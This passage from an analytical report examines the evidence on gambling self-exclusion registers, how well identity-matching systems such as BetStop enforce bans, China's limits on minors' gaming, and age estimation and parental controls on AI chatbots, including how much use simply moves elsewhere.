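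The second account does not fit either gambling term neatly. It is not displacement in the usual sense, because the supplier is the same, and it is not a breach, because OpenAI has promised only to restrict the linked account. A betting company that let an excluded customer open a new account would be in breach, because its duty is to refuse the person. Linking accounts to people requires identity checks, which have their own drawbacks.

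Character.AI is the closest parallel to a supplier that shuts out a whole group. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company can see those conversations end on its own app, but not whether a teenager who had talked to a character every evening then moved to another companion app, used a general chatbot for the same purpose, or stopped. A fall in use at one company therefore does not prove that the behaviour has stopped, just as a closed betting account does not prove that someone has stopped gambling.

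Age-check laws for pornography offer better data on where people go. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in American states that had passed such laws with searches in states that had not. Searches fell by 51 per cent for the largest site that complied and rose by 48 per cent for the largest site that did not. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make users appear to be somewhere else, rose by 24 per cent.

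In the terms used for gambling, moving to the non-compliant site is displacement, whereas a VPN lets someone keep using the site that was supposed to check their age. Comparing the percentages does not show how many people switched, because each has a different starting point. If the compliant site had 100 searches and the other had 50, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained 24. The study also measured searches by people of all ages, and many adults would rather use another site than hand over identification. It shows that substitution was large enough to appear in public search data, but not how many minors lost access.

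The main historical case for chatbots is Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass the block and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, both rose.

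This suggests that a block can lose much of its effect within days. But programmers have more technical skill than most people and had work to finish, and some may have recovered by going back to their old methods. There were also few rival chatbots in early 2023, so getting round the block was the obvious response. Someone blocked from one chatbot today could switch to another without a VPN, so the Italian figures may understate how easily people could now replace it.

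None of these three cases concerns a restriction that a user or family chose. Someone who sets a limit for themselves wants it to work, at least some of the time, while people affected by a law may never have wanted it. The Swedish results suggest that wanting a limit is not enough to make everyone keep to it, but they come from people with a severe problem. Quiet hours fall between these two situations, because the parent wants them and the teenager has only agreed to them.

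The formula for gambling harm also applies here, with time in place of money. If quiet hours end two hours of late-night chatting and the teenager spends half an hour on another app instead, the teenager regains most of the lost sleep. But if the other app has no protections for teenagers, that half hour may be riskier than the two hours it replaced, even though the teenager sleeps better.

Safety alerts pose a different problem because their protection depends on which conversations move. A teenager who knows that a parent may receive an alert could keep using ChatGPT for homework and take only the conversations about self-harm elsewhere. The teenager would then lose almost all of the protection while still using ChatGPT for almost everything else. An adult who has named a Trusted Contact could do the same. In both cases, OpenAI would see an account with no worrying messages, just as it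 would if the safeguard had succeeded.

A study of parental controls would therefore need to follow the teenager rather than the account. Researchers could recruit families willing to have a teenager's chatbot use recorded across all devices, and turn on quiet hours or alerts for a random half. Comparing total hours between the two groups would show how much use the controls prevented and how much moved elsewhere. To detect the more dangerous kind of displacement, they would also need to know what the conversations were about, which few teenagers would agree to share.

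## How much harm self-exclusion prevents

Three in four Gamstop users say they no longer gamble online, but some of them would have stopped without Gamstop. The harm a ban prevents is how much less harm people suffer after joining than they would have suffered otherwise. Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to infer it from a comparison group, which most studies of self-exclusion don't have.

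### Why people improve after they join

People often join a register when their gambling is at its worst. Suppose a man loses £300 in most months but £1,500 in an occasional bad one, and joins after a bad month. He would probably have lost about £300 the next month anyway. A researcher who compared the month before he joined with the month after would find that his losses had fallen by 80 per cent, even if the ban did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is likely to be large for self-exclusion, because many people join within a day of first considering it, often just after a heavy loss.

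Gambling problems can also end without any ban, and the longer a study lasts, the more of these recoveries it includes. Other people recover with help unrelated to the register. Gamstop Group tells the story of Deb, who went into residential treatment after a crisis in 2018 and also joined Gamstop for five years. She tried to get round the exclusion, failed, and now credits it with "ultimately saving my life". Comparing her life before and after cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the treatment, though she may be right. TalkBanStop reports that people do best when they combine blocking tools with support. The combination could be what helps, or people who seek several kinds of help could be more determined to stop.

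Researchers also lose touch with some participants, and people who have relapsed may be less willing to answer. According to GamCare's *New research*, Ipsos interviewed 30 users of British multi-operator schemes nearly three years after first speaking to them. These 30 were 71 per cent of the original group, a good rate for such a long gap. But the outcomes of the other 29 per cent are unknown, so the true share doing well could lie anywhere in a range 29 percentage points wide.

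*Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* shows how easily a study without a comparison group can mislead. The researchers tested a video tutorial for people returning to gambling after an exclusion. Those who watched it had fewer gambling problems than before they excluded themselves, and the improvement lasted at least a year. But people who had not watched it improved about as much, so the tutorial had no detectable effect. Without that comparison, it could have appeared to work. The researchers concluded that the exclusion itself had reduced problem gambling, but everyone in the study had self-excluded, so they could not tell whether people would have improved without it.

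### What Gamstop's users report

Ipsos surveyed Gamstop users between April and June 2024. Of those who answered, 75 per cent no longer gambled online and 48 per cent no longer gambled at all, so 27 per cent had stopped gambling online but still gambled in other ways, such as in betting shops.

Ipsos sent the survey to 175,000 users, and 4,651 (2.7 per cent) replied. With so few replies, even a modest difference in willingness to answer would affect the result. If only half of all users had stopped gambling online, but they were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the survey would still have shown that 75 per cent had stopped. In an earlier survey of 1,703 users, reported in Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*, 72 per cent were not gambling at all, compared with 48 per cent in 2024. Gamstop may have become less effective, but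 the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of users.

Some of the quarter who still gambled online had neither breached their exclusion nor moved to unlicensed sites. Only 8 per cent of respondents said they had used unlicensed sites. The rest of the quarter could have been buying National Lottery tickets, returning to licensed sites after their exclusion ended, or using sites that had failed to recognise them.

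Stopping gambling also does not end all the harm. More than one in four respondents said gambling still had a very negative effect on their finances or mental health. This was more common among people who still gambled online, but someone who has not bet for a year can still be repaying loans.

Ipsos found large improvements in relationships, finances and health among people who joined Gamstop. But it surveyed them only after they had joined, so the "before" ratings depend on memory, and people who feel better now may remember the past as worse than it was. Ipsos also had no comparison group, so its conclusion that Gamstop is an effective tool for reducing harm is stronger than its evidence.

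According to Credit Connect, people who chose the longest exclusion were more likely to have stopped gambling altogether. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling*, a study of accounts at a British online casino, reports a similar pattern. Most people who took short exclusions came back and then staked about as much as before. Only a minority came back after a long one, too few to test whether their betting had changed. Longer exclusions may work better, or people determined to stop may choose them.

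The wide ranges in *A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* have the same weakness, since none of its 19 studies was an experiment. Between 29 and 92 per cent of participants cut down their gambling. The share who met the criteria for pathological gambling, an older name for gambling disorder, was 61 to 95 per cent before exclusion and 13 to 26 per cent afterwards. Even the smallest gap between those ranges, from 61 to 26 per cent, is a fall of 35 percentage points. Crises passing and people dropping out probably don't explain all of that fall, but the review gives no way to work out how much they explain.

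### Comparing self-excluders with other gamblers

*Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* (Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues, 2019) compared the records of all 4,887 people who excluded themselves from the French poker site Winamax for the first time during a period of about six years with those of 4,451 players who had never done so. The comparison players were of the same sex, age and length of membership.

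| Group | Average loss in the four weeks before exclusion | Average loss in four weeks, a year after exclusion ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-excluders | €398.50 | €32.30 | −92% |
| Comparison players | €12.90 | €4.20 | −67% |

The comparison players' losses fell by two-thirds without any ban. If the self-excluders' losses had fallen by the same proportion, they would have been losing about €130 every four weeks instead of €32. On this calculation, the ban accounts for about €97 of the €366 fall, and nearly three-quarters of the improvement would have happened without it.

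This estimate could be too high or too low. The self-excluders' starting figure comes from the weeks just before they decided to stop, when their losses were probably unusually high. The comparison players' figure comes from the same dates, which had no special meaning for them, so some of the self-excluders' extra improvement may be regression to the mean. But the estimate could also be too low, because people who lose €13 a month can easily drift away from a poker site, while people who lose €400 may find it harder to stop without a ban.

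Luquiens and colleagues could not match the groups on how much they gambled. About 46 per cent of the self-excluders had lost more than €170 in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the comparison players. Among players who had lost that much, they found no statistically significant effect of exclusion on money lost, but the test included only 79 comparison players and could easily have missed a real effect. Among the players who spent the most time on the site, self-excluders cut their hours significantly more than comparison players did.

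All the figures come from one website, so a player who moved to a competitor would look like someone who had stopped. But the main measurements cover the period after the exclusion ended, when the players were free to return.

A fair comparison is also hard to find in surveys. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* (Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) compared 87 excluded gamblers in Switzerland with 259 others. The groups already differed significantly in income, debt and the severity of their gambling problems at the first survey. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they have measured, but they rarely have a good measure of how much someone wants to stop.

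### A randomised trial of a seven-day ban

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the ban, so motivation should be about equal in both groups. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites*, recruited 60 French online gamblers at moderate risk on the PGSI. Thirty excluded themselves from their favourite sites for seven days, with an interviewer's help, while the other 30 gambled as usual. The researchers interviewed everyone again after 15 days and after two months, and collected data from their gambling accounts.

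| Average change after two months | Exclusion group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money staked per day | −€13.85 | −€8.13 | 0.07 |
| Time spent gambling (minutes) | −26.7 | −10.3 | 0.27 |
| PGSI score | −2.26 | −2.38 | 0.83 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ban had no effect. None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standard of 0.05. The results after 15 days were no better for the ban.

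The control group's PGSI scores fell by more than two points without any ban. The PGSI normally asks about the past twelve months, so two interviews two months apart cover mostly the same period, and a real change in gambling can hardly explain such a fall. Some participants may have scored unusually high on the day they qualified, and others may have answered differently because researchers were monitoring them. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the ban with the exclusion group's 2.26-point improvement.

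Caillon and colleagues found that, after two months, the exclusion group felt more able to stop, had less of an illusion of control over the games, and had less desire to gamble. These three results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, but the researchers tested 11 outcomes at that point and did not correct for the number of tests. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 43 per cent. The three results could be real, but a larger trial would have to confirm them.

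The trial doesn't show that self-exclusion fails. With only 30 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations. The difference in amounts staked favoured the ban, and a bigger trial might have found it to be significant. The ban was also much weaker than the ones people choose through a national register, because it lasted a week, covered only selected sites, and applied to people who had not asked for it. Fifty-eight per cent of participants had never felt they had a gambling problem, and the researchers left out anyone in debt or in treatment.

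Another limitation is that the researchers measured gambling using account data from the last seven days on which each person had gambled. Someone who used to bet every day and now bets once a week would show no improvement if he stakes the same amount each time. A ban that mainly makes people gamble less often could therefore have worked without changing the figures for money and time.

A later French trial, published in December 2025, randomly assigned people who had already excluded themselves to either the standard procedure or one that suspended marketing for nine months, according to TrialX's *Impact of a self exclusion procedure*. Because both groups had self-excluded, the trial can show whether the longer pause in marketing helps, but not whether self-exclusion does.

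Researchers can also lose the benefit of random assignment if many participants don't do what they are asked. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, an experiment with Australian bettors, researchers asked one group to opt out of betting companies' marketing and send proof. They excluded 151 people who didn't provide it, which left 96. The control group, which had no such task, kept its less diligent members, so any difference between the groups could be partly due to diligence.

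A trial that refused a ban to people who asked for one would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead invite a random selection of gamblers to join a register, then compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. Nobody would be denied a ban, and differences in motivation would not distort the result. But in the Australian trial of messages about deposit limits, fewer than 1 per cent of recipients set a limit. If equally few people responded to invitations to self-exclude, researchers would need a very large sample to detect any effect on harm.

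### People who did not choose their ban

German casinos ban some customers who have not asked to be banned, which offers a different test of selection. If self-excluded gamblers improve mainly because they have decided to change, people banned by a casino or relative should improve much less. Kotter, Kräplin and Bühringer compared the two groups eight years after their bans. Both groups had cut down their gambling by similar amounts and quit at similar rates, according to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*.

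This is some of the best evidence that the ban itself matters, because motivation probably does not explain the whole improvement, but it does not rule out other explanations. Casinos ban people whose gambling has become visibly excessive, so they too may be at their worst. Some would have recovered over eight years anyway. Others may have found the motivation to stop after the ban, perhaps because it forced them to tell their families.

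The two kinds of ban may also differ in length. Third-party exclusions in Germany's current register, OASIS, are always indefinite, while people who exclude themselves can choose a fixed term. In Swiss casinos, self-exclusions are lifted more often than imposed ones. If the German casino bans followed the same pattern, longer bans could have made up for weaker motivation among people excluded by others, and the two groups would look alike even though motivation mattered.

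Another Swiss comparison, by Lischer and Schwarz, found that people with imposed bans had gambled more beforehand than people who had excluded themselves, but did not cut down more. Many excluded gamblers went to casinos in neighbouring areas. In Singapore, where families can apply for a ban, relatives who thought the ban had worked described relief and better household finances.

Third-party exclusion could protect people who would never sign up themselves, but Germany seldom uses it. Operators or relatives had requested only 9,832 (3.2 per cent) of the 303,876 exclusions in the 2024 OASIS figures, according to *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025). German law requires operators to exclude customers when they have reason to believe that someone is at risk of addiction or is betting beyond their means. Even if each of these third-party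 exclusions applied to a different person with a gambling disorder, they would cover only 0.7 per cent of the roughly 1.38 million such people in Germany.

Third-party requests made up 11.1 per cent of exclusions at casinos, but only 1.1 per cent for online slot machines and 0.7 per cent at gambling halls. Like Hayer and colleagues, Meyer suspects a conflict of interest, citing an estimate that problem gamblers account for about 60 per cent of turnover at German casinos. State ownership may explain part of the difference between casinos and gambling halls, since almost half of the casinos are state-run and the halls are private. OASIS does not record whether an operator or a relative made the request, so Meyer could not compare how often each does so.

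He also found no data on whether bans requested by families work better than those imposed by operators. His own figures count exclusions but don't track what happened to people afterwards, so they aren't evidence that third-party bans work. The evidence for that comes mainly from the casino study.

### An estimate of protective value

No study has directly measured how much harm self-exclusion prevents among everyone at risk. Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues (2024), in *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm*, reviewed 166 articles and found little evidence on which measures reduce harm across a population. A rough estimate is possible by multiplying four shares:

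protective value = uptake × share not undone by breach × share not displaced × share that would not have stopped anyway

All the inputs below except the last come from the best available surveys. The last, 70 per cent, is an assumption, because no study provides a figure for it.

| Input | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake among problem gamblers | 15.2% (pooled surveys, mostly by telephone) | 38% (British online gamblers) |
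| Not undone by breach | 67% (a multi-venue scheme) | 75% for breach and displacement combined (Gamstop users) |
| Not displaced | 51% (Swedish survey, 2022) | Included above |
| Would not have stopped anyway | 70% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| Protective value | About 4% | About 20% |

In the pessimistic case, 152 out of 1,000 problem gamblers enrol. Of these, 102 do not breach the ban, and 52 of those do not gamble elsewhere either. About 16 of the 52 would have stopped without the ban, so it prevents harm for the remaining 36, or 3.6% of the original 1,000 (0.152 × 0.67 × 0.51 × 0.70 = 0.036).

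In the optimistic case, 0.38 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.20. Out of 1,000 people, 380 enrol, 285 of them stay away from online gambling, and 200 of those 285 would not have stopped otherwise.

The inputs come from different countries and kinds of gambling, so neither result describes a real scheme. Some inputs also do not measure exactly what the formula needs. For example, the Swedish survey counted any gambling during an exclusion, including breaches, so the pessimistic case counts some failures twice. If the Swedish figure already covered all the breaches, the result would be 0.152 × 0.51 × 0.70, or 5.4 per cent.

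Both cases also treat any lapse as a complete failure. If people who lapsed suffered half the harm they would have suffered without the ban, the pessimistic result would double to about 7 per cent, and the optimistic one would rise to 23 per cent.

The formula is based on the share of people who enrol, but protective value is a share of harm. People who enrol tend to be heavy gamblers, so they may suffer more harm than other problem gamblers. If they suffered twice as much on average, the 15.2 per cent who enrol would account for 26 per cent of all harm, and the pessimistic estimate would be about 6 per cent.

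Other errors make the estimates too high. Uptake is probably lower than 38 per cent. If the self-exclusions on Germany's register in 2024 resembled those in international studies, 61 to 95 per cent of them would belong to people with a gambling problem. Dividing that number by the 1.38 million Germans with a gambling disorder gives an uptake of 13 to 20 per cent, much closer to the pessimistic figure. The formula also assumes that stopping gambling ends all the harm, but people can be left with debts and damaged relationships.

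The assumed 70 per cent may be the most serious source of error. In the poker study, the comparison players' losses fell by 67 per cent without a ban. If the same share of self-excluded people would have stopped anyway, only 33 per cent would remain to benefit, and the pessimistic estimate would fall to 1.7 per cent and the optimistic one to 9.4 per cent. These estimates are probably too low, because the comparison players were mostly light gamblers and a fall in average losses doesn't mean that people stopped. A better estimate of how many self-excluded gamblers would have stopped anyway would narrow the uncertainty more than another satisfaction survey.

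### Why a ban can help its users a lot and the population only a little

The estimated benefit is much larger for people who do enrol, because most of the at-risk group never join. A ban prevents 24 per cent of the harm they would otherwise have suffered in the pessimistic case and 53 per cent in the optimistic case. Either figure would be a respectable result for most treatments of a serious problem. People who say that Gamstop saved their lives can therefore be right even if the register prevents only a small share of all gambling harm.

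Improving uptake would also make more difference than improving any other input. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the pessimistic case, which starts at 3.6 per cent.

| Input | Starting value | Protective value if the input rises by 10 points | Protective value if the input reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 15.2% | 6.0% | 23.9% |
| Not undone by breach | 67% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
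| Not displaced | 51% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Would not have stopped anyway | 70% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Raising uptake by ten percentage points adds more than three times as much to the result as raising any other row by ten points, because uptake starts so low. A regulator should not try to raise the last row, since that would mean fewer people recovering without a ban. Small errors in the breach rate barely change the result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of self exclusion programs in reducing gambling harm* found that 26.7 per cent of users breached their exclusion, rather than a third, which would make the pessimistic result 4.0 per cent.

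New members might benefit less than existing ones, however. People who join only after a reminder or pressure from relatives may be less determined, and more of them may gamble elsewhere. If so, doubling uptake would produce less than double the benefit. In the German casino study, people who had not asked for a ban cut down their gambling about as much as those who had, which is encouraging. But nobody has tested whether this is also true of online gamblers, who can reach an unlicensed site without leaving home.

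## Enforcement by verified identity

A self-excluded person who opens a second account looks like a new customer unless the company can link the two accounts. Identity-linked enforcement means refusing service based on a person's verified identity, not only their account or device. It can prevent breaches, but it has no effect at suppliers that have no duty to check. In the pessimistic estimate, ending every breach would raise the protective value from 3.6 to 5.4 per cent.

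### How BetStop recognises people

BetStop, the Australian register, identifies people in four steps:

1. A person who wants to join gives a name, date of birth, address, email address and phone number. BetStop sends an email to verify the address and a one-time code to the phone. It then checks the other details against a government service that confirms what is on a driving licence, passport or similar document.
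2. A betting company sends BetStop the details it holds for a customer. According to ACMA's *Investigation Report* (2026) on the bookmaker Entain, these must include a name, date of birth, postcode, email address and mobile number.
3. BetStop compares the two sets of details and replies "Match", "No Match" or "Invalid". The average reply takes 0.003 seconds.
4. If there is a match, the company must refuse the customer and close any account the customer already has.

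The company never sees the list. Some companies would prefer BetStop to notify them whenever someone joins, but Eccles rejected this in his review of the register because nearly 200 companies would then hold copies of a sensitive list. The present design avoids this but needs a huge number of checks. *RWA Submission on the Statutory Review of BetStop*, from Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents large online bookmakers, reports 15.8 billion in the first year, or nearly 560,000 for each of about 28,300 registrations. The submission calls them all active, but they are probably total sign-ups, since ACMA counted only 23,182 active exclusions in September 2024.

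Companies choose when to check whether customers have self-excluded. Entain told the regulator that it checked when someone applied for an account, asked to reopen one, logged in or placed a bet, and that it also checked its customer list three times a day. Companies pay according to how often they check, which gives them a reason to check less. Responsible Wagering Australia wants fees based on market share, which would remove that reason. Dawson (2026), in *Dabble fined in Australia for gambling self-exclusion breaches*, reports that the bookmaker Dabble paid A$1.07 million in penalties, which would deter breaches by a company that expects the regulator to find out.

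### Why matches fail

BetStop and betting companies verify different things. Under anti-money-laundering law, many companies confirm a customer's full or preferred name, plus either a date of birth or an address. They can use bank or credit records instead of a government document. As a result, a company's record may not match BetStop's even when both are correct. For example, a company may hold an account for "John Smith" while BetStop has the same man as "Jonathan Smith", from his passport.

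ACMA therefore tells companies to send first and last names exactly as they appear on an Australian identity document, without nicknames or middle names. Even a company that does this can miss someone whose phone number or email address has changed since they opened the account. Some participants in the review suggested requiring registrants to confirm their details periodically.

Companies can also introduce the error themselves, as Palmerbet did in the case that Evans describes.

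Other mismatches are deliberate. One Entain customer joined BetStop on 22 August 2023, and Entain closed both of the customer's accounts that morning. On 25 May 2024 the customer applied for a new account, and BetStop reported a match. Five seconds later Entain sent a second request with slightly different details, BetStop found no match, and Entain opened the account. Within half an hour the customer also had an account with Entain's second brand. By then BetStop had identified the customer to Entain four times, but Entain did not check new applications against details from refused ones. It also had not verified the new contact details, even though BetStop relies on them.

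Another customer already had two Entain accounts when they joined the register in August 2024. Both stayed open because the details Entain sent did not match the register. In October Entain refused this customer a new account, then granted one within two minutes when the details changed. The next day its fraud team suspended the new account as a duplicate of one of the old ones. The team had therefore identified the customer, but the old accounts stayed open and Entain opened another a week later. The accounts closed only after the customer emailed to say they were on the register.

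ACMA found that Entain had unlawfully opened four accounts for these two people. The regulator had warned the industry about this tactic in March 2024, two months before Entain opened the first account. In December 2024 Entain introduced a system that brings each customer's accounts together. ACMA accepted an 18-month enforceable undertaking from the company. Breaches by the six companies ACMA acted against in January 2026 also included opening accounts for people on the register.

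The best-known case is a Sydney man who had chosen a lifetime ban covering every licensed bookmaker in Australia. According to Eccles, he got around the ban by registering with a different first name, email address and phone number, and lost over A$70,000. Kate Chaney's *How BetStop, the Albanese government's self-exclusion scheme for wagering, failed* (2024), a summary by an Australian member of parliament, puts the loss at nearly A$70,000. The man said he had opened accounts with about eight companies.

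### What approximate matching can catch

Approximate, or "fuzzy", matching treats two records as belonging to the same person if they are similar enough, so "Jon Smith" can match "John Smith". BetStop can use it to compare a company's records with the register, and a company can use it to find duplicate accounts among its own customers. Both BetStop's operator and the industry told Eccles that they had begun to do so.

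Responsible Wagering Australia argues that BetStop appears to require an exact match and should do more to match customers' details itself. But in one of the Entain cases, BetStop matched a customer despite a shortened first name because enough other details agreed, so it already tolerated some differences by October 2024. The suggestion may still be right, but it comes from companies that would rather have BetStop improve its matching than do more checks themselves.

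The choice of which details must match matters more than how strictly BetStop compares spellings. Suppose 40,000 adults live in one postcode and their birth dates are spread over 60 years, or about 22,000 days. On average, nearly two of them were born on any given date, so a rule that matched only postcode and date of birth would often block a stranger. If the surname also had to match, the rule would wrongly block almost nobody except twins. It would have caught the Sydney man, whatever first name he typed, if he had left those three details unchanged.

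A looser match also flags more people who have never excluded themselves. Entain reviewed almost 10,000 people whom its systems had flagged as possible matches, and 93 per cent needed no further action, leaving about 700 who did. Entain argued that suspending everyone flagged would have been unfair, so it let them bet up to a limit while staff checked further.

ACMA rejected this as a defence because checks made after an account opens cannot prevent the company from opening it. The regulator's position seems right for new accounts. Waiting for a document check is a small inconvenience for a new applicant, but a self-excluded person who gets an account can lose a lot of money in an evening. Suspending thousands of existing accounts would cause more disruption, so Entain's figure is a stronger argument in that case. But Entain produced the figure to defend itself, and better matching would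 also reduce the number of false alarms.

Comparing names cannot detect a self-excluded gambler who bets through his wife's account or asks a friend to place his bets, because the check correctly returns "No Match". To catch him, a company would have to look for other signs, such as a phone he used before his exclusion or payments from his bank card.

### How many people get round BetStop

ACMA, BetStop's operator and the industry all told the review that they think few people deliberately circumvent BetStop, but Eccles acknowledges that the true number is unclear. Complaints about deliberate circumvention are falling and run at about 20 to 30 a month. By the end of August 2025, ACMA had received 669 complaints of all kinds about BetStop, compared with nearly 48,000 registrations.

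Complaints are a poor guide because they come mainly from people who want something put right, including those who want their losses back. Someone who has got round his own ban and hidden it from his family has good reason to keep quiet. Complaint totals could therefore understate how often people get round the ban and overstate how often they dispute a bet.

Researchers could get a better figure by asking a random sample of registrants to share their bank records and counting payments to licensed bookmakers. This would miss bets that friends paid for, but it would find accounts under altered names if the gambler used his own money.

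### The free shot

Bookmakers told the review that some customers use a failed match to bet without risk, which the industry calls a "free shot". A customer joins the register, opens an account with details that will not match, and places large bets. He collects any winnings, but if the bets lose, he reveals that he is self-excluded and demands that the company cancel them.

The tactic can pay even if refunds are rare. Suppose a bet of A$100 has an even chance of winning A$90. If r is the chance that the company refunds a losing stake, the average result is:

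0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 100 × (1 − r)

Without refunds, the bettor loses A$5 per bet on average. He breaks even with a 10 per cent chance of a refund and gains A$20 with a 50 per cent chance. A company that pays refunds readily could therefore attract people who join the register only to exploit the refunds.

Refusing all refunds would end the free shot, but companies would then keep whatever self-excluded people lose, and so would profit from poor checks. A company that checked identity closely only when a customer withdrew money would profit even more. It would cancel the bets of excluded customers who had won and keep the money of those who had lost, so it would risk nothing on their bets.

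The best protection against both is to verify a customer's identity before the first bet. When that fails, a fine paid to the state removes the company's profit without rewarding the bettor. Refunds still matter to someone who lapsed and lost their rent money, and a regulator could allow them where the customer used true details and the company missed an obvious match.

The evidence that free shots happen is anecdotal and comes from bookmakers, who have an interest in portraying people who dispute losses as dishonest. Neither Eccles nor Responsible Wagering Australia gives a number. A customer who changes his details and later asks for his money back may have planned it, or may have relapsed and regretted it. The company's records would look much the same in either case.

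### Checks at log-in, at the door and on a card

Sweden's register, Spelpaus, controls every log-in at a licensed site and, according to Håkansson and Komzia, entry to the state-owned casinos. Swedish residents have a unique personal identity number, so a site can check that number against the register instead of relying on names, postcodes and phone numbers.

The identity number probably matters more than the timing of the checks. Entain already checked BetStop at every log-in and bet, but it sent the same mismatched details each time and got the same wrong result. Where the details match, Australian checks can work quickly. Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Statutory Review of BetStop* (2025), a submission from a campaign group, reports that in the group's own tests a registration soon stopped bets from an account in the same name. Unibet also kept self-excluded customers from betting, even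 though ACMA found that it had left 954 of their accounts open, 45 of them for 190 days or more.

Excluded Swedes who still gamble seem mostly to use suppliers that do not check whether they are excluded. Fewer borrow another person's identity, which explains at most 9 of the 41 patients in the Swedish gambling clinic's records who had gambled while excluded.

Betting shops and pubs with slot machines can use face recognition instead of relying on staff to remember hundreds of photographs. The system compares each visitor's face with pictures of excluded people and alerts staff to a likely match. South Australia requires its larger slot-machine venues to use such a system. Because the system checks faces, using someone else's card or name does not help an excluded person get in.

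A moderately reliable system could make a large difference. At the refusal rate in the British undercover tests, someone who tries three venues is almost certain to get into at least one. If cameras and staff together stopped nine visits in ten, each independently, the chance would fall to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). But the visits might not be independent, because a system relying on a poor photograph would miss the person at every venue.

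Face recognition also produces false alarms. With 1,500 visitors a day and an error rate of one in 1,000, staff would wrongly challenge one or two people daily. More importantly, an alert achieves nothing if staff ignore it, and they may have a commercial reason to do so. The number of alerts is a poor measure of how well a system works, for the same reason that detected entries are a poor measure of breaches. A fair test would send enrolled volunteers into venues and count how many of them staff turned away.

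Norway goes further by requiring players to identify themselves before gambling. Its state monopoly, Norsk Tipping, runs slot-style terminals that work only with a personal player card. The card lets the company refuse excluded players at any terminal and enforce spending limits. Norsk Tipping has applied a total loss limit of 20,000 kroner a month, which would be easy to avoid if people could play anonymously or with several companies.

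The Norwegian results are harder to interpret. Norway removed its old slot machines in 2007, before card-only terminals replaced them, and Lund (2009) found that both gambling and gambling problems fell among people who had played the old machines. Lund measured the effect of removing the machines, so the finding isn't evidence that the card requirement works. Anyone who borrows a card and its code can also use a terminal, and people can gamble on foreign websites without either.

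### China's limits on children's gaming

China has tried identity-linked enforcement on a much larger scale, for video games. In November 2019 the government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also required players to register under their real names. In 2021 it tightened the limit to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only.

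In *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 2019 limits reduced heavy play. They analysed over seven billion hours of play on more than two billion accounts before and after the rule took effect. Afterwards, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week as before.

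The study is strong evidence that the first rule did not cut heavy gaming overall, but weaker evidence about children, because the data did not identify which accounts belonged to minors. If minors had made up a tenth of heavy players and half of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen by only 5 per cent, and a rise among adults could have hidden that. The data also predate China's 2021 requirement that all games connect to a national system for verifying names. The study therefore tested a time limit with patchy identity checks and cannot show whether the stricter version worked.

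Later figures suggest a much larger effect, at least on children's own accounts. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. In late 2022 the industry's official association reported that more than 75 per cent of minors played for less than three hours a week.

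Tencent's figure counts only accounts that it knows belong to minors. If a boy switches to his grandmother's account, his play is counted as an adult's, so the figure falls even though he plays as much as before. The association's figure avoids this problem if the children answered honestly, but up to a quarter of minors could still have exceeded the limit of three hours in an ordinary week. Both sources had reason to please a government that had just cracked down on the industry. Most likely, many children did play less and a substantial minority used adults' accounts.

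Tencent evidently expected children to borrow adults' identities. In 2021 it began asking some people playing at night on accounts registered to adults for a face scan, and it treated those who refused or failed as minors. It also took action against businesses that rented out adults' accounts. Face scans make borrowing harder, but a child can still play if a grandparent is willing to take the scan.

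### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI does not ask most ChatGPT users to prove who they are. Since January 2026 it has relied on an age prediction system that uses the user's stated age, their activity and how long the account has existed. Adults whom the system misclassifies as minors can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity verification company.

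This arrangement corrects the error when an adult is classed as a minor, but not when a minor is classed as an adult. Suppose 1,000 people use the service, 100 of them teenagers, and the system recognises 90 per cent of the teenagers but wrongly classes 5 per cent of the adults as minors. It then places 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version, so a third of the people there are adults. The 45 adults can verify their age and leave. The 10 teenagers it missed have no reason to ask for a check, so they never get one.

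OpenAI could make the system stricter. If it then caught 95 teenagers but misjudged 10 per cent of adults, five more teenagers would be protected and another 45 adults would have to prove their age or accept restrictions. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how willing adults are to provide a face scan or a passport. The real error rates may be quite different.

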